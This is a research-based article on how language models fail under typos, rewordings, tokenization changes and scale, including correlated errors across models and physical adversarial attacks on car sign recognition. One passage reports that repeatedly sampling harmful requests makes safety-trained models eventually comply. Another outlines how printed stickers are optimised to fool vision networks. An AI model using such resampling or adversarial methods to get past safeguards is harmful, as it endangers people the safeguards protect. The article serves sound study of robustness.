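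The amount of diverted attention also poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. Llama-3.1-8B gave damaged tokens less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, yet it lost several times as much accuracy. The outcome depended far more on which word the typo hit. Among 237 answers that were right without typos, 77% turned wrong when a typo hit a number and 33% when it didn't. In another experiment, on problems that included an irrelevant sentence, typos in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. The same amount of damage in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

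To separate the effects of damaged words and diverted attention, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on clean and misspelt versions of a problem, then copied one part of the computation at a time from the clean run into the misspelt one. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each change restored on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters.

| Copied from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
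|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Embeddings | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

The margins of error are wide (41% to 103% for the 71% figure), and the results for Qwen3.5-9B were too noisy to show any recovery. Still, correcting only the attention made the results worse in all three models shown. With the corrected weights, the model attends to the right places in the text, but the embeddings there are still wrong. Reducing attention to unusual tokens also lowered scores, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. Models seem to use some of the "diverted" attention to piece together the intended word, so calling it a distraction is misleading.

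Researchers can isolate the effect of the token split by changing it without changing any letters. "Probable" is normally one token, but if the vocabulary also contains "prob" and "able", a researcher can feed the model those two instead. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public snapshots from its training. The effect of a different split inside the model shrank during training in every layer except the last, but never disappeared. The model had learned, mostly without being trained to, that different splits of a word mean the same thing.

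On programming tasks, resplit prompts (the same text split into different tokens) failed more often than prompts with typos. Jain and colleagues argue that if typos acted only by changing the token split, the two results should have been closer, so a substantial part of a typo's effect must come from the changed text. The comparison is loose because the resplit prompts also had more tokens than the misspelt ones. Still, it shows that a different split can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when every letter is correct. Occasionally, a resplit prompt led to a correct solution when repeated sampling from the normal prompt hadn't.

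### Harmless rewordings that flip an answer

Correctly spelt rewordings can change answers too. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, each with an original and a variant that used different names or another number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original and failed the variant. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the flips.

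| Model | All pairs | Changed names | Changed number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

They then looked for the layer at which each answer went wrong, using a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original problem and store its internal states at every layer.
2. Run it on the variant.
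3. At one layer, overwrite the states of the tokens that differ with the stored ones.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether the correct answer returns.

Han and colleagues patched a single layer at a time on 60 flips per model, which reversed 43 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The damage apparently passes through a narrow part of the network in Llama but spreads across many layers in the other two. When an answer flipped, the difference between the model's internal states for the original and the variant also tended to grow through the network, and it stayed small when the answer didn't flip. Knowing where the damage occurs helped only a little with repairing it. The best targeted repair corrected 12.2% of Llama's flips and a smaller share of the other models'.

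The flip rates are suspiciously high. The paper defines a flip as an answer that goes from right to wrong, so Mistral-7B's rate of 63.1% in the number-format group means it must have solved at least that share of the original problems. Zhu and colleagues measured only 39.7% accuracy on GSM8K for the next version of the same model. Different prompts and a different selection of problems could explain some of this gap, but the count may also include answers that were wrong to begin with. The rates also leave out answers that went from wrong to right, so they don't show how far overall accuracy fell.

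### Associations learned by accident

It is hard to predict which typo or name change will flip an answer, but other failures follow a pattern, and some can be traced to the training data. After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, write code and so on. They combine many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each dataset also teaches accidental associations between a style of question and a style of answer.

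In their simplest example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered the habit of contradicting the user.

Anthropic's training data is private, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has published the data. One collection contains about 250 examples that teach the model to reject false claims about inventions. In one example, the question is when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained more models with different numbers of these examples. The models rejected fewer true claims when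 they were trained on fewer of the examples, or when the data also included questions about real inventions, which is good evidence that the examples caused the problem.

Formal vocabulary had a similar effect. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of them are in a single collection of programming tasks. The finished model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody had asked for. The evidence here is a correlation between the data and the behaviour.

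Such associations can also distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of another part of Tülu 3's training data, where answers are usually short. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little. Someone comparing the two models in that layout would underestimate Tülu 3's ability to reason.

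These failures also persist when the prompt is reworded. Murray and colleagues took the 45 prompts that scored worst in each of nine experiments, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Apart from a weak result for unwanted mathematics, the models failed tens of percent of the time on average, only slightly less often than with the original wording. The probability of eliciting the failure is high across a group of similar wordings, unlike a one-off flip that may disappear when the user fixes a typo or rephrases the question. Many users who ask in the same style will therefore see the same failure.

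The percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into these failures, because a search program built the prompts. It combined features such as topic and tone, kept the combinations that led to the worst answers, and repeated the process.

### How much accuracy models lose

For a broader estimate, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied four families of changes to standard benchmarks:

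- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words;
- padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt;
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional remark;
- paraphrases.

A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. They judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the loss from the worst change in each family, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

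| Model | Word-level (points) | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each family, so a typical change lowers accuracy less. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 2% on MMLU, a wide-ranging set of exam questions. Larger models were only slightly more robust than smaller ones to word-level changes, but much more robust to padding and added context. Paraphrasing had little effect on accuracy except for GPT-5, though a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Average accuracy also doesn't reveal rarer failures, and rewording a prompt can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

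Even modest drops in score can change how models rank. When Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the order most. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings for these changes was 0.63 to 0.67. Some reordering is expected because the models' normal scores were often only a few points apart.

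The researchers also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

If a model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is zero when every version gets the same result and peaks at 0.25 when half are right. Variance within questions made up about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as sensitivity to wording, and they therefore treat these figures as upper limits.

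Changes to a prompt can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 45%, far more than either change did alone, and the order of the changes affected the result.

### Why studies disagree about strong models

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, got a much more reassuring result for typos. The study turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests at five levels of severity and ran them on four models. A model's "collapse point" is the first level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of normal. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under typos, paraphrases or formatting changes. Microsoft's small phi4-mini collapsed under typos at the second level.

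A collapse point can miss large drops in accuracy, because a model that normally scores 98% could lose 19 points without reaching it. Golsefid also reports an average accuracy that gives more weight to tests that changed more of the text. Typos did not lower this average for o4-mini, but they cut phi4-mini's from 72.3% to 47.2%.

| Study | Model | Typos | Questions | Accuracy without and with typos |
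|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golsefid | o4-mini | five levels | 751 variants of 100 arithmetic problems | 98.0% → 98.9% |
| Golsefid | phi4-mini | five levels | the same | 72.3% → 47.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | neighbouring key, one word in ten | 100 from each of four benchmarks | 90.8% → 81.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning on | the same | the same | 90.5% → 75.8% |

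Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether typos could alter numbers. Golsefid's tests had to keep every number intact, while Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers, where swapping two digits turns 48 into 84. The altered problem has a different answer, so a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. If a problem contains three numbers with two or more digits and each has a one-in-ten chance of a swap, at least one changes 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). GPT-5.4 lost 15 points to swapped letters on GSM8K with reasoning off and 23 with it on, so altered numbers could account for most or all of those losses.

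With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 also lost 16 points to keyboard slips on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Numbers rarely matter in those questions, so typos in numbers can't explain all of the lost accuracy. The same kind of typos lowered its score on GSM8K by only 4 points. Golsefid tested only school arithmetic, so the study doesn't show whether o4-mini would do as well on PIQA.

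Golsefid also screened the tests more strictly, using automatic checks to confirm that each altered problem kept its meaning. These checks rejected 21% of candidates. The screening makes the test fairer but may also remove the messy questions that cause trouble in practice. The severity scales also differ, because Golsefid graded typos by the share of the text that changed, while Zhu and colleagues counted damaged words.

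Both studies of strong models are small. Golsefid's 751 typo tests are variants of 100 problems, so they provide less information than 751 separate questions would. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions per benchmark, so each benchmark's result is uncertain by several points.

The studies agree more about weak models, which lose a lot of accuracy to typos in both studies. Within a model family, larger models seem to lose less. Swapped letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 28 points, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by only 13 in a smaller test. The results so far suggest that strong models handle typos well when the important information is intact, at least in simple arithmetic, but can lose 10 points or more on other kinds of question.

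Tests on exam questions may not predict how models behave in more open-ended uses. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) made similar changes to patients' messages, adding typos and extra spaces or making the tone more uncertain or dramatic. These changes altered the treatment advice that language models gave, and often made the models more likely to tell patients to manage at home.

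### Repairs at the moment of answering

Zhu and colleagues found that typos hurt GPT-5.4's performance more when the model reasoned before answering. Keyboard slips lowered its score by an average of 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

The evidence for this is thin. The 5.4-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points if all the samples are treated as independent, though the true uncertainty is probably smaller because both settings used the same questions. Reasoning also had opposite effects on different benchmarks, raising the loss from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, but halving it from 16 to 8 on PIQA.

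Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit from reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the three most damaging word-level changes. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering raised its overall accuracy, but only reduced its loss from the changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The two studies used different models and typos, so they don't directly contradict each other, and neither suggests that reasoning solves the problem.

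Correcting the prompt before the model answers it worked poorly in Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K. With swapped letters, it lowered accuracy further on both because it often replaced a misspelt word with the wrong dictionary word. When the model rewrote the prompt itself, it recovered half the loss from keyboard slips on GSM8K, but its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it changed the passage the questions were about. When Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the prompt instead, it recovered the whole loss from keyboard slips on BoolQ but made no difference in the other three tests. Each result comes from 100 questions.

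Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that looks for damaged words by their unusual tokens. It found most of them and restored the original word about two-thirds of the time, but accuracy didn't reliably improve on any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Its wrong guesses were often worse than the typos, because a correctly spelt wrong word changes the question without the visible sign of error that a typo leaves.

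Training on text with deliberate errors may make models better at reading misspelled words, but no method can recover information the prompt no longer contains. If a user types 84 instead of 48, the result is a valid number made of ordinary tokens, and the rest of the question often gives no hint that it is wrong.

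## Why rare failures become routine at scale

The failures that typos and rewordings cause are often common enough to show up in tests of a few hundred questions. Much rarer failures usually don't show up, yet a widely used model can produce them every day because it answers so many queries.

### From one query to billions

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of queries. A single query succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for the others, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

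1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected number of failures is np, since each query adds p to the total. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on np. For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
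| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The last two columns nearly match in the top rows but diverge in the lower ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a million queries and treats the expected number of failures as equal to the probability of at least one, but that approximation works only when np is well below 1. At a failure rate of one in a million, a million queries produce one failure on average, but 37% of the time they produce none.

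Large chatbots operate at volumes far beyond the last row of this table. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. A failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,600 failures a day, or one every 33 seconds. Daily messages had grown 5.8-fold from 451 million a year earlier, so the failure rate would have had to fall by 83% to keep the daily number of failures constant.

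OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer daily message count, but ChatGPT has grown from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to more than 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now around 4.5 billion a day. That could be too low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

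### What a clean test leaves open

Developers test models on far fewer queries than users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. Suppose a model passes m independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ᵐ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

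(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m = 2.996/m. After m clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/m, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3%, which is compatible with three million failures in a billion queries. There could also be no failures at all, because the rule gives only an upper bound.

By the same rule, a developer needs about 3N tests without a failure to be 95% confident of fewer than one expected failure in N queries. For one day of ChatGPT messages at the 2025 volume, that is 7.9 billion tests, or three days of the service's traffic. The rule also applies to the miles a self-driving car must cover without a crash.

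Even the 3/m bound is too optimistic if the tests are not independent. A thousand tests might consist of ten rewordings of each of 100 problems. If all ten versions of a problem succeed or fail together, the thousand tests count as only 100, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%.

The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the model must stay the same after the test. Users can't always check whether the model has changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of questions about applying rules with exceptions rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April. The model's name was the same, and Anthropic had announced no new version. An unannounced drop in accuracy would make an earlier clean test misleading.

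### How risk concentrates in a few queries

A failure rate can average over queries with very different elicitation probabilities. Suppose one query in a million has a 50% chance of eliciting a failure, and every other query has a one-in-a-billion chance. A billion queries will include about 1,000 of the high-risk kind, which will produce about 500 failures, while the rest will produce about one. The high-risk queries therefore account for about 99.8% of the expected failures.

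If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n queries, the chance that at least one answer fails becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues use this formula and forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a large deployment from those in a small test. When queries arrive independently from one distribution, the expected number of failures for a given number of queries depends only on the average elicitation probability. Concentrating the risk in a few kinds of query therefore doesn't add failures, but it does affect who experiences them. A person whose work involves the dangerous kind of query gets bad answers to half of those queries, while almost everyone else sees a reliable product.

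When the risk is concentrated in one kind of query, targeted testing is far more effective than random testing. A thousand randomly chosen queries have only a 0.1% chance of including one of the dangerous kind, but a tester who guesses what that kind looks like will expose it with a handful of samples. Fixing that one weakness then removes nearly all of the risk.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in school arithmetic. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem template by changing names and numbers. In one template, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b rarely failed, but about 82% of its failures came when the fraction of golf balls that were blue was 2/7. In one answer, it correctly found 84 golf balls but then calculated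 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 81% of failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template and 86% of failures by a small Qwen model on a third.

These are the most striking cases, and the method favoured finding concentrated failures. The researchers counted a failure only when the majority vote over many answers was wrong, which filters out one-off mistakes. They tested just three fairly small models and left out combinations with too few failures to analyse. Still, a tester who relied on intuition would probably have missed that 2/7 was harder than other fractions.

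### Failures that people repeat on purpose

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on what people choose to ask. Hardly anyone would have typed "SolidGoldMagikarp" into GPT-3 by chance, but once people knew about the token, anyone could reproduce the failure.

Publicity can raise the number of failures quickly. At the 2025 volume, a kind of query that makes up one in a million messages and fails half the time would cause about 1,300 failures a day. If a widely shared post led 100,000 people to try it once each, they would add 50,000 failures, even though the model hadn't changed. A failure rate measured before the post would no longer apply to the queries the model was receiving. Publicity can also lead to a faster fix, because the developer learns of the failure too.

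An attacker can repeat a query that rarely works until it succeeds. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, by the same formula as before. To measure how often repeated attempts succeed, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests and had an automated judge score the answers.

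| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth and smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6% to 99.5%. Some of the increase could come from the judge wrongly flagging harmless answers. If it did so once in 10,000 answers, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The judge's error rate can't have been that high on Olmo-3-7B, where only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer, but the rate may differ between models.

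An attacker can also reword the request, keep the version that works best and share it. People who copy it start with a high elicitation probability and don't have to search for an effective wording themselves.

### Errors over many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and editing the results. One request to an agent can involve hundreds of chances to fail, so counting user messages underestimates how often failures can occur. Within OpenAI, agentic work with its Codex tool already accounts for 99.8% of the tokens that models produce each week, according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence*.

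The formula for n queries also applies to n steps. If each step fails independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. In 1,000 steps it is 63%. For a 99% chance that all 100 steps succeed, each step can fail at most about once in 10,000 times.

The steps in a task probably do not fail independently, because they share a model, a set of instructions and a growing record of earlier work. If each of 100 steps has an overall failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5% under independence. With any form of dependence, it is at least 0.1%, when all the steps fail together, and at most 10%, the sum of the individual chances. Since 9.5% is close to the maximum, correlation between failures would mean that fewer tasks contain an error but those tasks contain more of them. The per-step rate can also rise during a task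 if an early mistake makes later steps harder, and a forecast based on steps tested separately would then be too low.

A failed step also doesn't always ruin the task. If the agent notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the rate of unrepaired mistakes drops from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of at least one unrepaired mistake over 100 steps falls from 9.5% to 1.0%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment with planted errors showed that models differ in how well they recover from mistakes. Noticing a mistake does little good when the action can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file.

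Repeating a step is a poor way to recover from an error when the model makes the same mistake again. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, used two sets of documents for each question. It compared how often a model failed on the second set after failing on the first with how often it failed on the second after succeeding on the first. If errors were independent of the question, the ratio of these rates would be 1. It was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model.

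*MortarBench* concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation, but the ratio alone doesn't prove that. A model that answers easy questions correctly and guesses at random on hard ones would also tend to fail both versions of the same question. Either way, a second attempt after a failure fails much more often than you would expect from the model's average accuracy.

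### One model behind many products

Suppose 1,000 clinics use software to read scans, and each clinic's software has a 1% chance of misreading a particular unusual kind of scan. If the programs fail independently, about ten will misread it, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If all the clinics use the same model and it always gives the same answer to the same scan, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, but only the shared model can produce 1,000 errors from one flaw, which is called a common-mode failure.

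Many products share a supplier. OpenAI reports that its models reach more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. The businesses may use different models, instructions and safeguards, so a single flaw needn't affect them all, but their systems are far from independent.

Economists and computer scientists call such reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

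Random sampling makes copies of a language model differ a little, but not enough to make them independent. If the errors of n copies have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the copies carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

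### Whether different models fail independently

Using models from several companies would solve this problem if the models failed on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of that assumption, measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

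Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture, and each factor raised agreement by about 7 points on the larger leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost no protection. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

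Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models agree on answers marked wrong, which could partly explain the finding that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. They then scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Average scores were still above chance, at roughly 0.09 to 0.17 depending on how similar the models were. The score doesn't distinguish between models being drawn to the same wrong answers and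 models finding the same questions hard, but both cause systems to fail together.

They also looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They measured how similar two models' ordinary writing is by how well a compression program can shrink their texts together, after accounting for how often each character occurs. The least similar pairs scored 0.086 for shared errors, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Differences in the texts' meaning showed no such trend. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

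Whether two models make the same errors may depend more on how capable they are than on which companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with only 0.07 for pairs of one leading and one open-weight model. The pattern was weaker on a second benchmark, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others. Shared errors would also weaken safeguards in which one model checks another.

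When models share errors, a second opinion from another model can repeat the first one's mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Giving weak models equal votes also lowered the majority vote's accuracy.

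*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed the same 11. Six recommended the same operation for a patient who needed nonsurgical treatment. The cases were chosen to be hard, so the share of joint failures is a poor guide to ordinary medicine. Pairs of systems also both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, only somewhat more than the 66.8% expected if the systems were independent.

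The size of the correlation is uncertain, partly because it depends on who grades the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions. The average correlation in correctness was 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another. Among questions that at least one model failed, the share that most models failed was 47% with the first method and 14% with the second. The correlation was positive with both methods, but a buyer choosing between one supplier and several would draw very different conclusions from each.

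### Whether scale raises the risk to each user

Scale increases the number of failures, but if the failure rate p stays the same, a person who sends ten queries is no more likely to get a bad answer when a billion other people use the service too. The benefits also grow with use, so 2,600 failures a day may be a good record for 2.6 billion messages. For minor harms that affect only the person asking, the total number of failures therefore matters less than how the model's failure rate compares with that of the alternatives, such as a search engine or a hurried colleague.

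The total number of failures still matters to whoever has to deal with them. A company that must investigate every serious complaint needs enough staff to handle them all, and a regulator deciding which problem to tackle first will reasonably look at total harm.

The objection fails when one person's query can harm others. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the victims might never have used the model themselves. Their risk grows with the total number of queries from all users. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic answer is one in a trillion per query. At 2.627 billion queries a day, the chance of at least one in a year is 62%. A single user has almost no chance of causing the catastrophe, even over a lifetime of queries, but still faces roughly that 62% chance each year that someone else will.

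Correlation can also raise the risk to an individual without raising the failure rate of any single decision. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated job applications to firms that each interview the top quarter of candidates. If 20 firms ranked candidates independently at random, 0.3% of candidates would be rejected by all of them (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected everywhere. If every firm used the same model with the same job description, 75% would be rejected everywhere, because all the firms would interview the same people.

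Some of these rejections are correct. Every firm in the simulation was filling the same job, so good independent recruiters would also agree that some candidates were unsuitable. But a suitable candidate whom one model misjudges can normally apply elsewhere, and this helps less when the next firm's model makes the same error.

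## Failures of vision systems on the road

Thousands of self-driving cars can run the same software, so a flaw in how it interprets a street is present in all of them. Research on deliberate attacks mostly concerns perception, such as whether a sticker can keep a car from detecting a stop sign. In several of the failures behind recent recalls, however, the car had detected something unusual but responded to it wrongly.

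### What a physical perturbation must survive

The noise that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon was added directly to the image file. Someone attacking a car's camera can only change an object in front of it, such as a road sign, and many things alter the added pattern before it reaches the network. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sun and shade change the colours again. As the car approaches, the sign grows from a few pixels to hundreds and the viewing angle shifts. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 60 in two seconds, so a pattern that fools the network in only one of them may have no effect.

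*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) separates two requirements for a printed attack. The printed pattern must stay close to the computed one, and the camera's distorted picture of it must still mislead the network. To meet the first, attackers penalise colours that print badly. To meet the second, they adapt gradient methods, which normally raise the loss on a single image, to raise the average loss over many views simulated with random changes in distance, angle, brightness and so on. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint has a low average loss, so the search moves towards patterns that work from most viewpoints.

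This robustness usually requires a much larger change than the faint noise in the panda picture. Physical attacks therefore tend to limit the area they cover rather than the change to each pixel, often producing a visible sticker or patch. The altered sign still counts as an adversarial example if a person would read it correctly.

### The stop-sign experiments

The best-known demonstration is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They trained a network that distinguished 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. They then used its weights to design a few black and white stickers to make it classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". On a real sign, the stickers looked like ordinary vandalism.

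The researchers first photographed the sign from distances of 5 to 40 feet and from several angles, and the network gave every photo the wrong label they had chosen. They then filmed the sign from a moving car and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames.

These results made the threat look serious, but the tests were simpler than real driving. The network received pictures cropped to the sign, so it didn't have to find the sign in a street scene, and no vehicle acted on its output. The attackers also had full access to the network's weights. A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, carried out without such access.

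### Tests on commercial cars and current systems

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, investigated how general such successes are. They took four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tested the feature that shows drivers the signs it has detected. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign, each in two versions designed with different substitute models, for 30 combinations in all.

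In 28 of the 30, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, it worked every time, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. One success came from the 2018 sticker method, which had a published transfer rate of 18.9%, while a method with a rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

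The 84 failures across 28 combinations are hard to attribute to luck, but three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The tests took place in afternoon sun at 5 mph, a speed that gives the camera many chances to see the sign. Hiding a sign from a faster car might be easier.

One reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared. When the researchers showed a sign for a second and then removed it, these cars still registered it a minute later as they drove past its location. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of working at all ten (0.9¹⁰). Memory makes it easier to get a car to detect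 a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. A 10% chance at each of ten independent moments gives a 65% chance of at least one success.

When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car had none and still resisted all six attacks tried on it.

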